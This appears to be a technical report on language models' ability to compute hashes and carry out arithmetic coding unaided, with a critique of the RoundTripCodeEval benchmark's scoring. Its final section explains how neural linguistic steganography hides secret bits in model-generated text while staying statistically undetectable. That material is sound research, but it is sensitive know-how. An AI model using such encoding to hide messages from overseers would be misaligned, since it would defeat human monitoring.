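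SHA-256 spreads changes widely even before the first round. Selvakumar and Ratastogi found that changing a single bit in a block of zeros changed between 507 and 709 of the 2,048 bits in the expanded message, depending on which bit they chose. Calculation mistakes also spread. A wrong value of T₁ in the last round makes only two of the eight output words wrong, but a mistake in any of the first 61 rounds is likely to make all eight wrong.

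A hash with one wrong digit is useless. People use hashes to check whether two inputs are identical, such as a downloaded file and the original, or a typed password and the correct one. A program comparing hashes will reject one with 63 of its 64 digits correct, just as it rejects a random one. A reader cannot fix the error as they might fix a misspelt word, because nothing in the hash shows which digit is wrong.

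### Recalling a hash, or writing a program for one

A correct hash doesn't prove that a model computed it, because the model could have memorised it. The MD5 hashes of the empty string, the letter "a" and "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" appear on many web pages, as do the hashes of common passwords. As with base64, a fair test needs new random inputs.

An error can sometimes show that a model recalled a hash instead of computing it. A program's output on Rosetta Code shows a hash for "a" with only 31 digits, because the program dropped a leading zero. A model that gave the same 31 digits would almost certainly be repeating that published mistake.

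Writing a program that computes a hash is a different skill from computing one, because the model has to know the algorithm but the computer does all the arithmetic. In a test log on Carlini's website, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a C program for CRC-32, a checksum that detects accidental damage to data but offers no security. The compiled program printed the correct value for the string "correct horse battery staple".

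In *Automated Creation of Source Code Variants of a Cryptographic Hash Function Implementation* (2024), GPT models rewrote the source code of SHA-1, an older hash function. Some of the rewritten programs produced 40 hexadecimal digits, the correct length for SHA-1, but the wrong hash. A model answering directly can make the same kind of mistake even more easily, since any 40 hexadecimal digits will look right to a reader.

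### What tests exist

The only direct attempt to have a language model compute hashes without tools appears to be an undated hobby project, *Can Transformers Compute Hash of a String?*, in which naxalpha trained small models on random strings paired with their MD5 hashes. A 21-megabyte model still produced garbage after about 25,000 training steps, and a model about 16 times larger had not learned the task after 50,000. These results are almost no evidence about prompted models, because naxalpha's models had to learn MD5 from examples alone and answer without writing out intermediate steps, whereas a large commercial model has probably read descriptions of the algorithm and can write out each step.

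In Pai and Xian's MD5 experiment, gpt-oss-120b came much closer to following the procedure, but it used tools or other copies of itself for the arithmetic. It still lost track of the numbers or skipped rounds, so accurate addition alone wouldn't have been enough to compute the hash.

Neither *StringLLM* nor *AICrypto* tests whether models can compute a hash unaided. *StringLLM* contains hashes from ten different functions, but only as strings for models to cut, reverse or join. In *AICrypto*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on cryptography, including 150 code-breaking challenges. They let the models use a computer for those challenges because they considered large-number computation a weakness of language models.

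None of these works tests whether a prompted model can compute a complete MD5, SHA-1 or SHA-256 hash purely by writing text. Nor do they test unaided models on CRC-32, AES (the standard modern cipher) or hash functions with fewer rounds. The argument that models can't compute hashes unaided is therefore an extrapolation from results on simpler arithmetic, mostly from small open models and models from 2025 or earlier. The argument is strong for a model that answers immediately, but much weaker for a 2026 reasoning model that can write out and check tens of thousands of tokens of working.

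## How does arithmetic coding work, and how often do models carry it out correctly?

Arithmetic coding turns a whole message into one number between 0 and 1, and longer messages generally need more digits. Unlike hashing, it has a published test in which language models worked without tools. The best model, QwQ-32B, was correct in about 13% of encoding attempts and about 2% of decoding attempts. Both figures are hard to interpret because the scoring seems to accept encoded numbers that are right to only about three decimal places, and many of the decoding problems have no recoverable answer. The models tested all date from early 2025 or before.

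### Narrowing the interval

The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each symbol a share as wide as its probability. To encode a symbol, it keeps that symbol's share, discards the rest, and divides what remains in the same proportions for the next symbol. Said (2004), in *Introduction to Arithmetic Coding*, writes the rule in terms of the interval's lower end and its width:

new lower end = lower end + width × c(s)

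new width = width × p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of the symbol s, and c(s) is the total probability of the symbols listed before it.

Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so c is 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.8 for C. Encoding "BAC" takes three steps. The notation [0.5, 0.8) means the interval includes 0.5 but not 0.8.

| Symbol | Lower end | Width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
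| Start | 0 | 1 | [0, 1) |
| B | 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | [0.5, 0.8) |
| A | 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | [0.5, 0.65) |
| C | 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.62 | 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 | [0.62, 0.65) |

Any number in the last interval stands for "BAC". The bits 101000, read as a binary fraction, are 40/64, or 0.625. Whatever bits follow, the number stays below 41/64, or about 0.641, so these six bits identify the message. Five bits would be too few, because they fix the number only to within 1/32, slightly wider than the interval. Said's general formula for the number of bits is −log₂ of the final width, rounded up. For a width of 0.03, that is 5.06 rounded up to 6. More probable symbols narrow the interval less, so more probable messages get shorter codes.

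To decode, the program finds the share that contains the number, writes down its symbol, subtracts the share's lower end and divides by its width. Then it repeats the process with the result:

- 0.625 lies in B's share, from 0.5 to 0.8. (0.625 − 0.5) / 0.3 = 0.4167.
- 0.4167 lies in A's share, from 0 to 0.5. (0.4167 − 0) / 0.5 = 0.8333.
- 0.8333 lies in C's share, from 0.8 to 1.

The decoder also needs a signal to stop, since another division would give 0.1667 and a fourth letter, A. In *Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression*, Witten, Neal and Cleary (1987) mark the end of every message with a special symbol.

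Small numerical errors change the message. If the encoder rounds 0.62 to 0.6 and sends that, the decoder still gets B and then A, but its third value is 0.6667, which lies in B's share, so the message becomes "BAB". An error in an earlier step corrupts more of the message. Suppose the encoder writes the upper end of the second interval as 0.7 instead of 0.65. It then places C between 0.66 and 0.7, and the midpoint, 0.68, decodes to "BBA", in which only the first letter is correct.

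### Why the numbers grow, and how real coders keep them short

With exact arithmetic, each letter of the A, B, C alphabet can add a decimal place to the ends of the interval, so after 100 letters each end can have 100 decimal places. Identifying a typical message of that length takes about 45 of those digits, and a coder that drops any of them too early will probably corrupt the end of the message. In an example from Witten and colleagues with a six-symbol alphabet, the five symbols "eaii!" already narrow the interval to between 0.23354 and 0.2336.

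Practical coders avoid long numbers by rescaling. Once the whole interval lies in the upper half of the range, the next bit of the output must be 1. The coder writes that bit, subtracts 0.5 from both ends of the interval and doubles them. If the interval lies in the lower half, the coder writes 0 and doubles both ends. A narrow interval can also straddle the midpoint, which leaves the next bit unknown. Witten and colleagues handle this case by stretching the interval around the midpoint and counting one pending bit. When the next bit is settled, the coder writes it and then writes the pending bit as its opposite.

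Applied to "BAC", the procedure goes as follows.

| Symbol | Interval after narrowing | What the coder does | Interval after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | [0.5, 0.8) | Upper half, so it writes 1 | [0, 0.6) |
| A | [0, 0.3) | Lower half, so it writes 0 | [0, 0.6) |
| C | [0.48, 0.6) | Straddles the middle, so it stretches the interval twice and owes two bits | [0.42, 0.9) |
| End | – | Writes 1, the two owed 0s and one more 0 to finish | – |

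The result is 101000, the same six bits as before, but no end of an interval ever had more than two decimal places.

The program that Witten and colleagues published stores both ends of the interval as 16-bit integers, from 0 to 65,535, and represents probabilities as whole-number counts. After every symbol it rescales until the interval covers more than a quarter of the range, so the interval can't become too narrow to divide. Rounding at every division makes the code slightly longer, but it doesn't cause decoding errors because the decoder rounds in exactly the same way. Moffat, Neal and Witten later improved the design to need less precision and fewer multiplications.

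Rescaling would spare a language model working without tools from handling an ever-longer number, but it would add bookkeeping. For each symbol, the model would do two multiplications with results of up to ten digits, two divisions, and then a variable number of comparisons, subtractions and doublings, while keeping track of how many output bits it had deferred. According to University of Washington's *Practical Arithmetic Coding*, scaling also makes decoding somewhat more complicated. The model would have to round consistently, because the decoder can only reverse rounding that follows a fixed rule.

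### Predicting text and coding it are separate jobs

When a language model is used to compress text, it supplies a probability for every possible next token, and an ordinary program does the coding by narrowing the interval. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) gives the rule for narrowing it, which is the same as in the "BAC" example except that the probabilities change after every token. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the code's length as approximately the sum of −log₂ p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that predicts text well therefore produces short codes even if it can't do the multiplications itself, such as 0.3 × 0.15.

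RoundTripCodeEval, a compression benchmark that Maveli and colleagues published in July 2026, tests whether models can also do the coding themselves, without the program.

### How RoundTripCodeEval works

The benchmark has 250 synthetic inputs, from a few characters to several hundred long. Some are patterned strings, such as "ABABABAB", keyboard rows or DNA sequences. The rest imitate server logs, configuration files and small tables. For each of four algorithms, a model encodes every input and decodes its coded version. It does each task twice, once with the Python function for that task in the prompt and once with only the function for the opposite task, which it has to invert.

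For arithmetic coding, the model also gets a count of every character, including an end marker, and uses these counts as the probabilities. The correct encoding is the midpoint of the final interval, written as a decimal. The model does the calculation itself, without running a program. The decoding tasks start from the correct code instead of the model's own, so an encoding error doesn't carry over into decoding, despite the benchmark's name.

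The prompt includes a worked example, with reasoning, for a simple, unrelated function. But it tells the model to give no explanations or reasoning and to verify its answer with a round-trip check, which would be difficult without writing anything down. Reasoning models write out their thinking anyway, and Maveli and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens per reply. The other models probably answered almost immediately. The benchmark therefore compares models that wrote out their working with models that mostly didn't.

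### Results for arithmetic coding

The main results cover 15 open models with 1 to 33 billion parameters. Only three, all reasoning models, encoded more than 1% of inputs correctly in a single attempt. The figures below are for tasks whose prompt contained the matching function.

| Model | Encoding, one attempt | Encoding, pass@5 | Decoding, one attempt | Decoding, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 12.6% | 27.6% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
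| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 21.1% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.9% | 11.2% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Best of the other 12 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Oddly, QwQ-32B encoded better when given only the decoder, with a pass@5 of 41.6%. Maveli and colleagues suggest that inverting the decoder is easier than simulating the encoder. That isn't obvious for arithmetic coding, because the two functions share most of their lines and the decoder is longer. The model may have relied more on what it learned about the algorithm in training than on the code in the prompt.

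QwQ-32B's successes were concentrated on a minority of inputs. If every input had been equally hard to encode, its 12.6% success rate per attempt would have produced a pass@5 of about 49%, but its pass@5 was 27.6%. Its scores fit a total of about 174 inputs, not 250. If the total was 174, it encoded 48 inputs correctly at least once, with slightly under half of its attempts on them correct, and decoded four, with 16 of 20 attempts correct. If the missing inputs were left out because its replies ran out of tokens or couldn't be read, counting them as failures would lower its pass@5 for encoding to 19%.

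Most models could handle only very simple inputs. In a separate breakdown by input, ten of 20 models solved "QWERTYUIOP", nine solved "UUUUUUUU" and four solved "ABABABAB". None solved a short configuration file that begins "# Default values for mychart". Nearly every model failed on inputs of more than 100 characters.

### Three other ways to compress a text

Run-length encoding replaces repeated characters with a count, so "aaabbbcc" becomes "a3b3c2". Lempel–Ziv–Welch coding (LZW) builds a dictionary of strings that have already appeared and writes a number for each one. Huffman coding gives common characters short bit patterns and rare ones long patterns. It finds these patterns by repeatedly merging the two least common items until all the items form one tree. The table gives QwQ-32B's results for all four algorithms.

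| Algorithm | Encoding, one attempt | Encoding, pass@5 | Decoding, one attempt | Decoding, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 32.0% | 57.6% | 26.1% | 53.2% |
| LZW | 15.5% | 18.0% | 9.2% | 12.6% |
| Arithmetic coding | 12.6% | 27.6% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Huffman | 0% | 0% | 4.3% | 7.9% |

Run-length encoding needs no arithmetic beyond counting, but the best model still failed two attempts out of three. Most of the benchmark's logs and configuration files contain few consecutive repeated characters, so the correct answer is usually a very long list in which nearly every count is 1. The failures are more likely to come from a slip somewhere in that long list than from the difficulty of any single step.

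On LZW, by contrast, QwQ-32B's pass@5 was only slightly higher than its score for one attempt, so it either could encode a given input nearly every time or couldn't do it at all. Some of the easy inputs barely test the algorithm. "QWERTYUIOP" contains no repeated strings, so its LZW code is just the ASCII codes of its letters, such as 81 for Q and 87 for W. 16 of 20 models solved it.

The failures look most severe on Huffman coding. Across all 15 models and both versions of the encoding task, the only correct answer apparently came from Phi-3.5 mini. Maveli and colleagues conclude that no model can handle the several stages of building the tree and producing the code. There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion.

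A text usually has more than one valid Huffman code, because the encoder can merge equally common characters in different orders and compress the text equally well. The benchmark's own program breaks these ties according to the internal workings of a Python data structure called a heap. The benchmark accepts only the code that this program produces, so a model could build a valid Huffman code and still score zero.

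The other reason is that QwQ-32B's edit similarity for Huffman encoding was also 0.00. An answer consists of a list of bytes, a table of bit patterns and a padding length, so even a badly wrong answer in the right format should share some characters with the correct one. A score of zero suggests that the answers had the wrong format or that the scoring program couldn't read them. The models may still be unable to do Huffman encoding, but these zeros aren't good evidence of it.

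Maveli and colleagues write that decoding was easier than encoding for most combinations of model and algorithm, with arithmetic coding as the exception. But the two strongest models were better at decoding than encoding only for Huffman coding. On the other three algorithms, both were worse at decoding when the prompt included the matching function.

### Three decimal places are enough to pass

The benchmark's tolerance for encoded numbers is 0.001, both relative and absolute, according to an appendix on a self-revision experiment. The main results presumably used the same rule. Under such a rule, an answer passes if it meets either condition. Encoded numbers are always below 1, so the absolute tolerance is looser, and an answer passes if it is within 0.001 of the correct number.

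This is reasonable for "UUUUUUUU". The input is so repetitive that its final interval is about 0.043 wide, and an answer within 0.001 of the midpoint would decode correctly.

"QWERTYUIOP", by contrast, has ten different letters and an end marker, each with a probability of 1/11, so its final interval is (1/11)¹¹ wide, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹². The scoring accepts a range more than 500 million times as wide. The interval is already narrower than 0.001 after three letters, so a model could encode only "QWE", pick any number in the resulting interval, and pass. A correct decoder would probably turn that number into "QWE" followed by the wrong letters.

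QwQ-32B's 12.6% is therefore the share of attempts in which it got the start of the calculation approximately right. The share in which its number decodes to the original text can't be higher, and could be much lower for varied inputs. A better test would check whether the model's number falls inside the final interval, which takes one line of code.

Lenient scoring also makes the failures on long inputs more puzzling. The configuration file that no model solved has about 87 characters, but its interval is narrower than 0.001 after the third character. Later mistakes hardly change the answer, provided the model keeps narrowing inside the interval it has reached. A gradual loss of precision therefore can't explain these failures, and the compounding formula doesn't apply to them in the usual way. The models must have made a mistake near the beginning, lost track of the interval, or failed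 to give a usable answer. The beginning is hard because the file contains about 30 different symbols, and the model has to sort them and add up their counts before it can place the first character. A model that tried to work through all 87 characters might also have run out of tokens.

Edit similarity is even less useful for arithmetic coding because it treats every digit of a decimal alike. An answer of 0.9318 scores 80% to 90% when the correct value is 0.6318, even though the wrong first digit puts it in a different part of the range.

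### Decoding problems that nobody could solve

Decoding is scored more strictly than encoding, because the model has to recover every character of the text, with no equivalent of the 0.001 tolerance. The scores of 27.6% for encoding and 2.3% for decoding therefore reflect different standards. Maveli and colleagues call the difference a twelvefold collapse and attribute it to the numerical fragility of running the interval arithmetic backwards. Decoding does need more digits, but much of the gap could come from the scoring.

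For many inputs, the code lacks the digits needed to recover the text, because the reference encoder, which the paper prints in full, doesn't rescale the interval as it narrows. It stores the ends of the interval as ordinary Python floating-point numbers, which hold 53 significant bits, or about 16 decimal digits. Once the interval is too narrow for that precision, its two ends become the same number or neighbouring ones, and encoding more characters has almost no effect on the result. Two long texts with the same character counts and the same opening can therefore get the same code.

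The configuration file, for example, carries roughly 400 bits according to its character counts, so a 53-bit number can identify only about the first dozen characters. No decoder, including the benchmark's own, can recover the rest from that number. A reader who knew such files well might guess the remaining text from the opening and the counts instead of decoding it.

Whether a text fits within the limit depends on how much information it contains, not on its length. A hundred repetitions of U would fit, but log lines of about 100 varied characters must exceed the limit, as must most configuration files and probably most of the tables. These are three of the benchmark's four families of inputs, so the highest possible decoding score is well below 100%, although the exact figure would depend on the mix of inputs.

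Maveli and colleagues interpret the low scores as a sign that models lack the internal coherence needed to reverse a procedure. The arithmetic decoding scores can't support that conclusion, because even a perfectly coherent mathematician with unlimited paper would fail many of the same problems. The results for run-length encoding and LZW are sounder, since both methods use whole numbers and lose no information.

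Some of the decoding failures still count against the models. The code for "QWERTYUIOP" needs only about 38 bits, which fit comfortably in a floating-point number, and other short strings are even easier. QwQ-32B apparently decoded just four inputs.

### Asking the model to revise its answer

Maveli and colleagues also tested whether QwQ-32B could correct itself. In each of two rounds, the model criticised its previous answer, then either kept or rewrote it. On a subset of arithmetic-coding problems, the first round improved the scores, especially when the model had to invert the function it was given. The second round added little, and accuracy stayed far below 100%. They conclude that self-criticism repairs superficial errors but not failures to track the algorithm's state.

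The experiment gave the model little chance to repair such failures. When criticising its answer, the model was instructed not to infer the correct value, which ruled out the most obvious check, repeating the calculation. When rewriting the answer, it was instructed to give the final answer without analysis. The generation length was also set to 512 tokens and capped at 1,024, compared with 16,384 in the main test. QwQ-32B relies on long written reasoning, so these limits probably removed much of its ability.

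In another respect, the procedure helped the model. It stopped as soon as the model gave the correct answer, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Someone using a model unaided has no signal that an answer is correct. We therefore can't tell from the results how much a model would gain or lose by checking its arithmetic coding properly.

### Training on worked solutions

Fine-tuning produced much higher scores. Maveli and colleagues ran the reference programs on the benchmark's inputs and recorded every variable at every step. They had Qwen3-32B rewrite the recordings as step-by-step explanations, then trained QwQ-32B on those explanations. Each algorithm had between 87 and 98 usable recordings. After training, pass@5 at the less random of two sampling settings was as follows:

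| Algorithm | Encoding | Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| LZW | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Arithmetic coding | 78.6% | 30.8% |
| Huffman | 0% | 35.0% |

The number of test items appears to have been very small. The arithmetic coding score of 78.6% for encoding matches 11 correct answers out of 14, and the 30.8% for decoding matches 4 out of 13. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90% for encoding and from about 13% to 58% for decoding. At the more random setting, the scores were 70% and 15%.

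Training alone also may not explain the change from 27.6% to 78.6%. Maveli and colleagues discarded recordings longer than 3,000 lines, and the fine-tuned model's test items may have come from the same filtered set. If so, they would have been easier on average than the original 250 inputs. The tolerance of 0.001 presumably applied here too.

Maveli and colleagues take the gap between encoding and decoding as evidence that the model learned the surface form of the explanations without learning how to reverse the algorithm. That may be right, but simpler causes are possible. The loose scoring of encoding and the limits of floating-point numbers would produce a gap in the same direction. Training also cut each example off at 2,048 tokens, so for longer inputs the model may never have seen the end of the calculation or its answer. The score for Huffman encoding stayed at exactly zero even after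 training on correct solutions, which adds to the suspicion that the answer format or the scoring was at fault.

### Is tokenisation to blame?

The way a model's tokenizer groups digits affects long addition, but Maveli and colleagues argue that it isn't the root cause of failures at arithmetic coding, for two reasons. The Llama and Qwen models split numbers differently, with Llama combining about three digits in a token, but both families score poorly. And QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B have the same tokenizer and number of parameters, but QwQ-32B averages 15.71 on arithmetic coding, against 8.45 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

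Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B each encoded 0.72% of inputs correctly in a single attempt. The comparison between them is weak because accuracy is so close to zero that a better tokenizer could double it with hardly any visible effect.

The two Qwen models differ more than their averages suggest. The averages combine exact match, pass@5 and edit similarity, and edit similarity accounts for about 8.1 of Qwen2.5-Coder's 8.45 points. By exact match on encoding, QwQ-32B scored 12.6%, more than fifty times Qwen2.5-Coder's 0.24%. Something other than the tokenizer clearly has a large effect, and Maveli and colleagues attribute the difference to training in reasoning.

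But tokenisation could still hurt performance. Two models with the same tokenisation can score far apart, and both might still do better without it. QwQ-32B also had the advantage of writing out its working, which can split up long tokens. Tokenisation could therefore be a serious handicap for a model that answers immediately and a minor one for a model that writes out its steps. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would have to keep the model fixed and change the input, for example by putting spaces between the digits. The benchmark didn't include such a test.

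### Stronger models

The largest model in the main results has 33 billion parameters, and none of the 15 is a closed commercial model. Maveli and colleagues list GPT-4o mini among their models but give no score for it. No published test seems to cover arithmetic coding without tools on any leading commercial model from 2025 or 2026. Such a model could therefore score higher than QwQ-32B, especially on short messages. No one appears to have tested a model on the integer version of the algorithm with rescaling either, which avoids the floating-point problem and is used in practical compressors.

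## What does an interval-based steganographic encoder need at every step?

Steganography hides the fact that a message exists, whereas encryption hides only its content. An interval-based steganographic encoder hides a message by running arithmetic coding in reverse. A good compressor turns text into bits that look random, so the matching decompressor turns random-looking bits into text. If the probabilities come from a language model, the text reads like something the model wrote.

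In the published encoders, ordinary software does all the interval arithmetic. At every step, the software needs the model's probability for each possible next token and an exact record of the interval. The receiver must be able to reproduce both.

### From bits to words and back

Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019) built such an encoder around GPT-2 in *Neural Linguistic Steganography*. It treats the secret bits as a binary fraction between 0 and 1 and applies ordinary arithmetic decoding to it. At every step, the encoder divides the current interval in proportion to GPT-2's next-token probabilities, and the token whose share contains the fraction becomes the next token of the text. It stops once the text is compatible with only one message. In the earlier "BAC" example, 101000 would be the secret message and "BAC" the text that carries it.

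The receiver runs the same model on the text, repeats each division and keeps the share of the token that appears. *Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding* (Shen, Ji and Han, 2020) gives an example in which the secret bits begin 100101. "Hello" has the share from 0.45 to 0.6, and "my" then has the part from 0.5625 to 0.6. The receiver can't determine even the first bit after "Hello", because the share straddles 0.5, but knows the first four after "my", because every binary fraction in that range begins with 1001. Bits aren't tied to particular words, so a mistake at one word can corrupt all the bits that are still undecided.

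### What counts as normal text

The encoder has to fool an observer who reads the text and wants to know whether it hides anything. The standard measure of success is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Cachin proposed for this purpose in 1998, according to Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *When Provably Secure Steganography Meets Generative Models*. If P is the distribution of ordinary text and Q is the distribution that the encoder produces, it is

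D(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x) / P(x))

with the sum taken over all possible tokens or texts x. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and in that case no observer can do better than guess.

Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the encoder uses 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 because of some error.

| Token | True probability | Probability used | log₂(used / true) | Contribution |
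|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.263 | 0.158 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.100 |
| Total | | | | 0.058 bits |

An observer who knows both distributions can keep a score, adding 0.263 bits for every A and subtracting 1 bit for every C. If hidden and ordinary texts are equally common, the observer's best guess after one token is right only 55% of the time. But the score of a text from the encoder rises by an average of 0.058 bits per token, or 11.6 bits over 200 tokens if the same distributions apply throughout. The encoder is about 3,000 times as likely as the model to produce a text with that score. An observer who initially believed that one text in 1,000 hid a message would now put the odds that this one does at about three to one.

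Scores for individual texts vary around this average with a standard deviation of about 5 bits. Even so, an observer who flagged as suspicious every text with a positive score would classify roughly 98% of 200-token texts correctly.

Chen and colleagues reverse the order of the two distributions to get D(P ‖ Q), which is 0.068 bits per token in this example. This is the average rate at which the score of an ordinary text falls. The two versions are usually close when the error is small, but figures from papers that use different versions aren't strictly comparable.

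Real models produce a new distribution at every step. Shen and colleagues use the fact that the relative entropies of the steps add up, and combine it with a result called Pinsker's inequality to limit what any observer can achieve. If hidden and ordinary texts are equally common, and D is the total for the whole text in bits, the observer's chance of guessing correctly is at most

½ + ½ √(D × ln 2 / 2)

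Ziegler and colleagues measured a relative entropy of 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats (about 6 × 10⁻⁸ bits) when they used GPT-2's probabilities unchanged. If that figure is per token, an observer given 1,000 tokens would correctly guess whether they hide a message at most 50.2% of the time.

All these measurements compare the encoder's text with the model's ordinary output, not with human writing. An observer who treats every machine-written text as suspicious doesn't need to detect the hidden message.

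### A message that looks random

The secret bits replace the random numbers normally used to pick a model's next token, so they have to behave like random numbers. Plain text doesn't, because in the usual eight-bit encoding every English letter begins with a 0. A message that starts with a letter therefore always gives a fraction below 0.5. With the probabilities above, the first token would always be A, although ordinary sampling would pick A only half the time.

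Shen and colleagues therefore describe encrypting the message first, which makes its bits look like fair coin flips. Ziegler and colleagues also tried compressing the message with the language model, using an empty context. This gives nearly random bits and makes the hidden message about as long as the text that carries it. But compression has no secret key, so anyone with the same public model and context could undo it.

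In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, Yan and Murawaki (2026) warn that using the same random bits for several choices can leave a detectable pattern, even if the message is encrypted. Their encoder uses a key shared by the sender and receiver to generate a new pseudo-random number for every token.

### Every probability, in the same order

To place a token's share of the interval, the program needs that token's probability and the probabilities of every token listed before it. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a 20-token text involves about a million probabilities.

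Many encoders keep only the most likely tokens. This makes the text more fluent and the program faster, but also makes the text easier to distinguish from the model's unrestricted output. If the kept tokens had a combined probability of Z, discarding the rest adds −log₂ Z bits of relative entropy at that step. When Shen and colleagues kept GPT-2's top 300 tokens on news text, they measured an average relative entropy of 0.209 bits, more than three times that of the A, B, C example. Keeping 900 reduced it to 0.152 bits.

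The divergence depends heavily on the direction of the comparison. D(P ‖ Q) is infinite, because a single token from outside the top 300 proves that the text didn't come from this encoder. The divergence also depends on which ordinary text is used for comparison. According to *OD-Stega* (Huang, Just and colleagues, 2024), current models usually leave out the least likely 1% to 5% of the probability anyway, so a similar cut by the encoder would add little or no divergence from their output.

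Shen and colleagues' own method chooses a different number of tokens at each step. In one example it kept 10 tokens after "Following the retreat", where "of" was an obvious continuation, and 1,059 after "Following the retreat of the". Its strictest setting allowed truncation to contribute at most 0.01 bits per step, but the measured total on news text was 0.117 bits, so most of that must come from something else. Rounding is a plausible source, since the program used 26-bit numbers, but the experiment didn't isolate it.

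The receiver needs the same list of probabilities as the sender, in the same order. Suppose the secret fraction is 0.55, which falls in B's share from 0.5 to 0.8. If the receiver's program lists the tokens as A, C, B, it will place B between 0.7 and 1 and recover a different number. The receiver also needs the same model and preceding text. In Yan and Murawaki's scheme, both sides must also agree on the message length in advance.

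Tiny numerical differences are harder to avoid. Yan and Murawaki point out that the same model can give slightly different probabilities on different hardware, though they don't measure how often this makes recovery fail. The receiver still sees the right tokens but calculates their shares wrongly. If the first division is off by one part in a million, the recovered fraction will be off by about the same amount, so only about the first 20 bits are reliable unless both programs round the difference away. The sender and receiver therefore need identical numbers, and agreement to several decimal places isn't enough.

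### Exact bookkeeping of the interval

In Yan and Murawaki's tests, a GPT-2 token carried an average of 5.93 bits, so it typically narrowed the interval to about one-sixtieth of its previous width. A program that stored the interval's ends as 26-bit numbers and never rescaled them would run out of precision after four or five tokens. Ziegler and colleagues solve this with a fixed-precision version of arithmetic coding, as practical compressors do.

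Yan and Murawaki use range coding, a close relative of arithmetic coding that works with large whole numbers instead of fractions. A 16-bit message becomes a number from 0 to 65,535, such as 20,219, and the program narrows the range until it contains only that number. Longer messages need much longer numbers, with up to 39 decimal digits for a 128-bit message and 2,467 for an 8,192-bit one. The standard number format for model probabilities was too imprecise, so they used Python's decimal module, which lets the programmer choose how many digits to keep, and they warn that recovery could fail without it. On GPT-2, the program hid 1,555 bits per second with 128-bit messages and 605 with 8,192-bit ones.

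If the sender and receiver round differently, the receiver gets the wrong message. Even when they round the same way, rounding can keep the encoder from choosing tokens with exactly the model's probabilities. In Yan and Murawaki's example, a token with a probability of 0.65 gets the range from 0 to 42,598.4, which contains 42,599 of the 65,536 possible messages. That is 65.001%, so the error is negligible. But if the full range has narrowed to 16 whole numbers, a share of 0.65 may contain 11 of them, or 68.75%.

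Yan and Murawaki's remedy is to move the secret number at every step by a shared pseudo-random amount, wrapping around at the end of the current range. The number is then equally likely to lie anywhere in the range, including between whole numbers, so each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns it. The receiver, who has the key, reverses the moves. Yan and Murawaki prove that this gives a relative entropy of zero at every step if the moves are truly random.

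The proof is less convincing about where the text ends. Their encoder stops once it has hidden the whole message, usually when the text's probability under the model has fallen to about 1 in 2¹²⁸ for a 128-bit message. They argue that an observer can't efficiently calculate the chance of stopping at a given point without the model's details or the encoder's internal state. But anyone with a copy of a public model and the preceding text can calculate the text's probability, and a collection of texts that all stop near the same value would look odd. The result of zero therefore covers the choice of each token but not the length of the text.

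Chen and colleagues show more generally that, for ordinary arithmetic coding, the relative entropy per symbol is below 2/n for a sequence of n symbols. It approaches zero as the sequence grows, but the total can still be almost 2 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, a total of 2 bits only guarantees that an observer is right at most about 92% of the time, so the bound on its own gives little protection.

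### Text that splits into the same tokens

The encoder chooses tokens, but the receiver gets ordinary text and has to split it into tokens again, possibly in different places. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the encoder writes "mount" and "ain" as separate tokens, but the receiver's tokenizer reads "mountain" as one. The receiver then looks up the share of a token that the encoder never chose, and everything recovered after that point is likely to be wrong.

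Huang and colleagues found that this happened less than twice per 10,000 hidden bits with Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. At a rate of exactly two per 10,000, about 2.5% of 128-bit messages and 18% of 1,000-bit messages would fail. Since the sender has the same tokenizer as the receiver, the sender's program can check whether the text decodes correctly and generate a new text if it doesn't. Fewer than 10 of 100 texts, each 25 tokens long, needed a second attempt.

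Discarding the failures slightly reduces security because it removes some texts that the model would ordinarily produce. If the program discards 10% of texts, the relative entropy rises by at most 0.15 bits for the whole text, however long it is, which is far less than the effect of keeping only 300 tokens.

### How much these encoders can hide

In theory, a token can carry on average as many bits as the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which measures how unpredictable the token is. A choice among four equally likely tokens can carry two bits, and a token with probability 1 can carry none. Yan and Murawaki compared several methods using random 128-bit messages and the models' full vocabularies.

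| Method | Bits per token, GPT-2 | Bits per token, Llama 2 7B | Relative entropy per token, GPT-2 | Bits hidden per second, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 5.86 | 3.53 | 0.00195 | 1,025 |
| Range coding with random moves | 5.93 | 3.57 | 0 | 1,555 |
| Iterative minimum-entropy coupling | 4.16 | 2.48 | 0 | 27 |

Arithmetic coding and range coding both use nearly all the available entropy. Llama 2's text is more predictable than GPT-2's, so hiding a 128-bit message takes about 36 tokens with Llama 2, compared with 22 with GPT-2.

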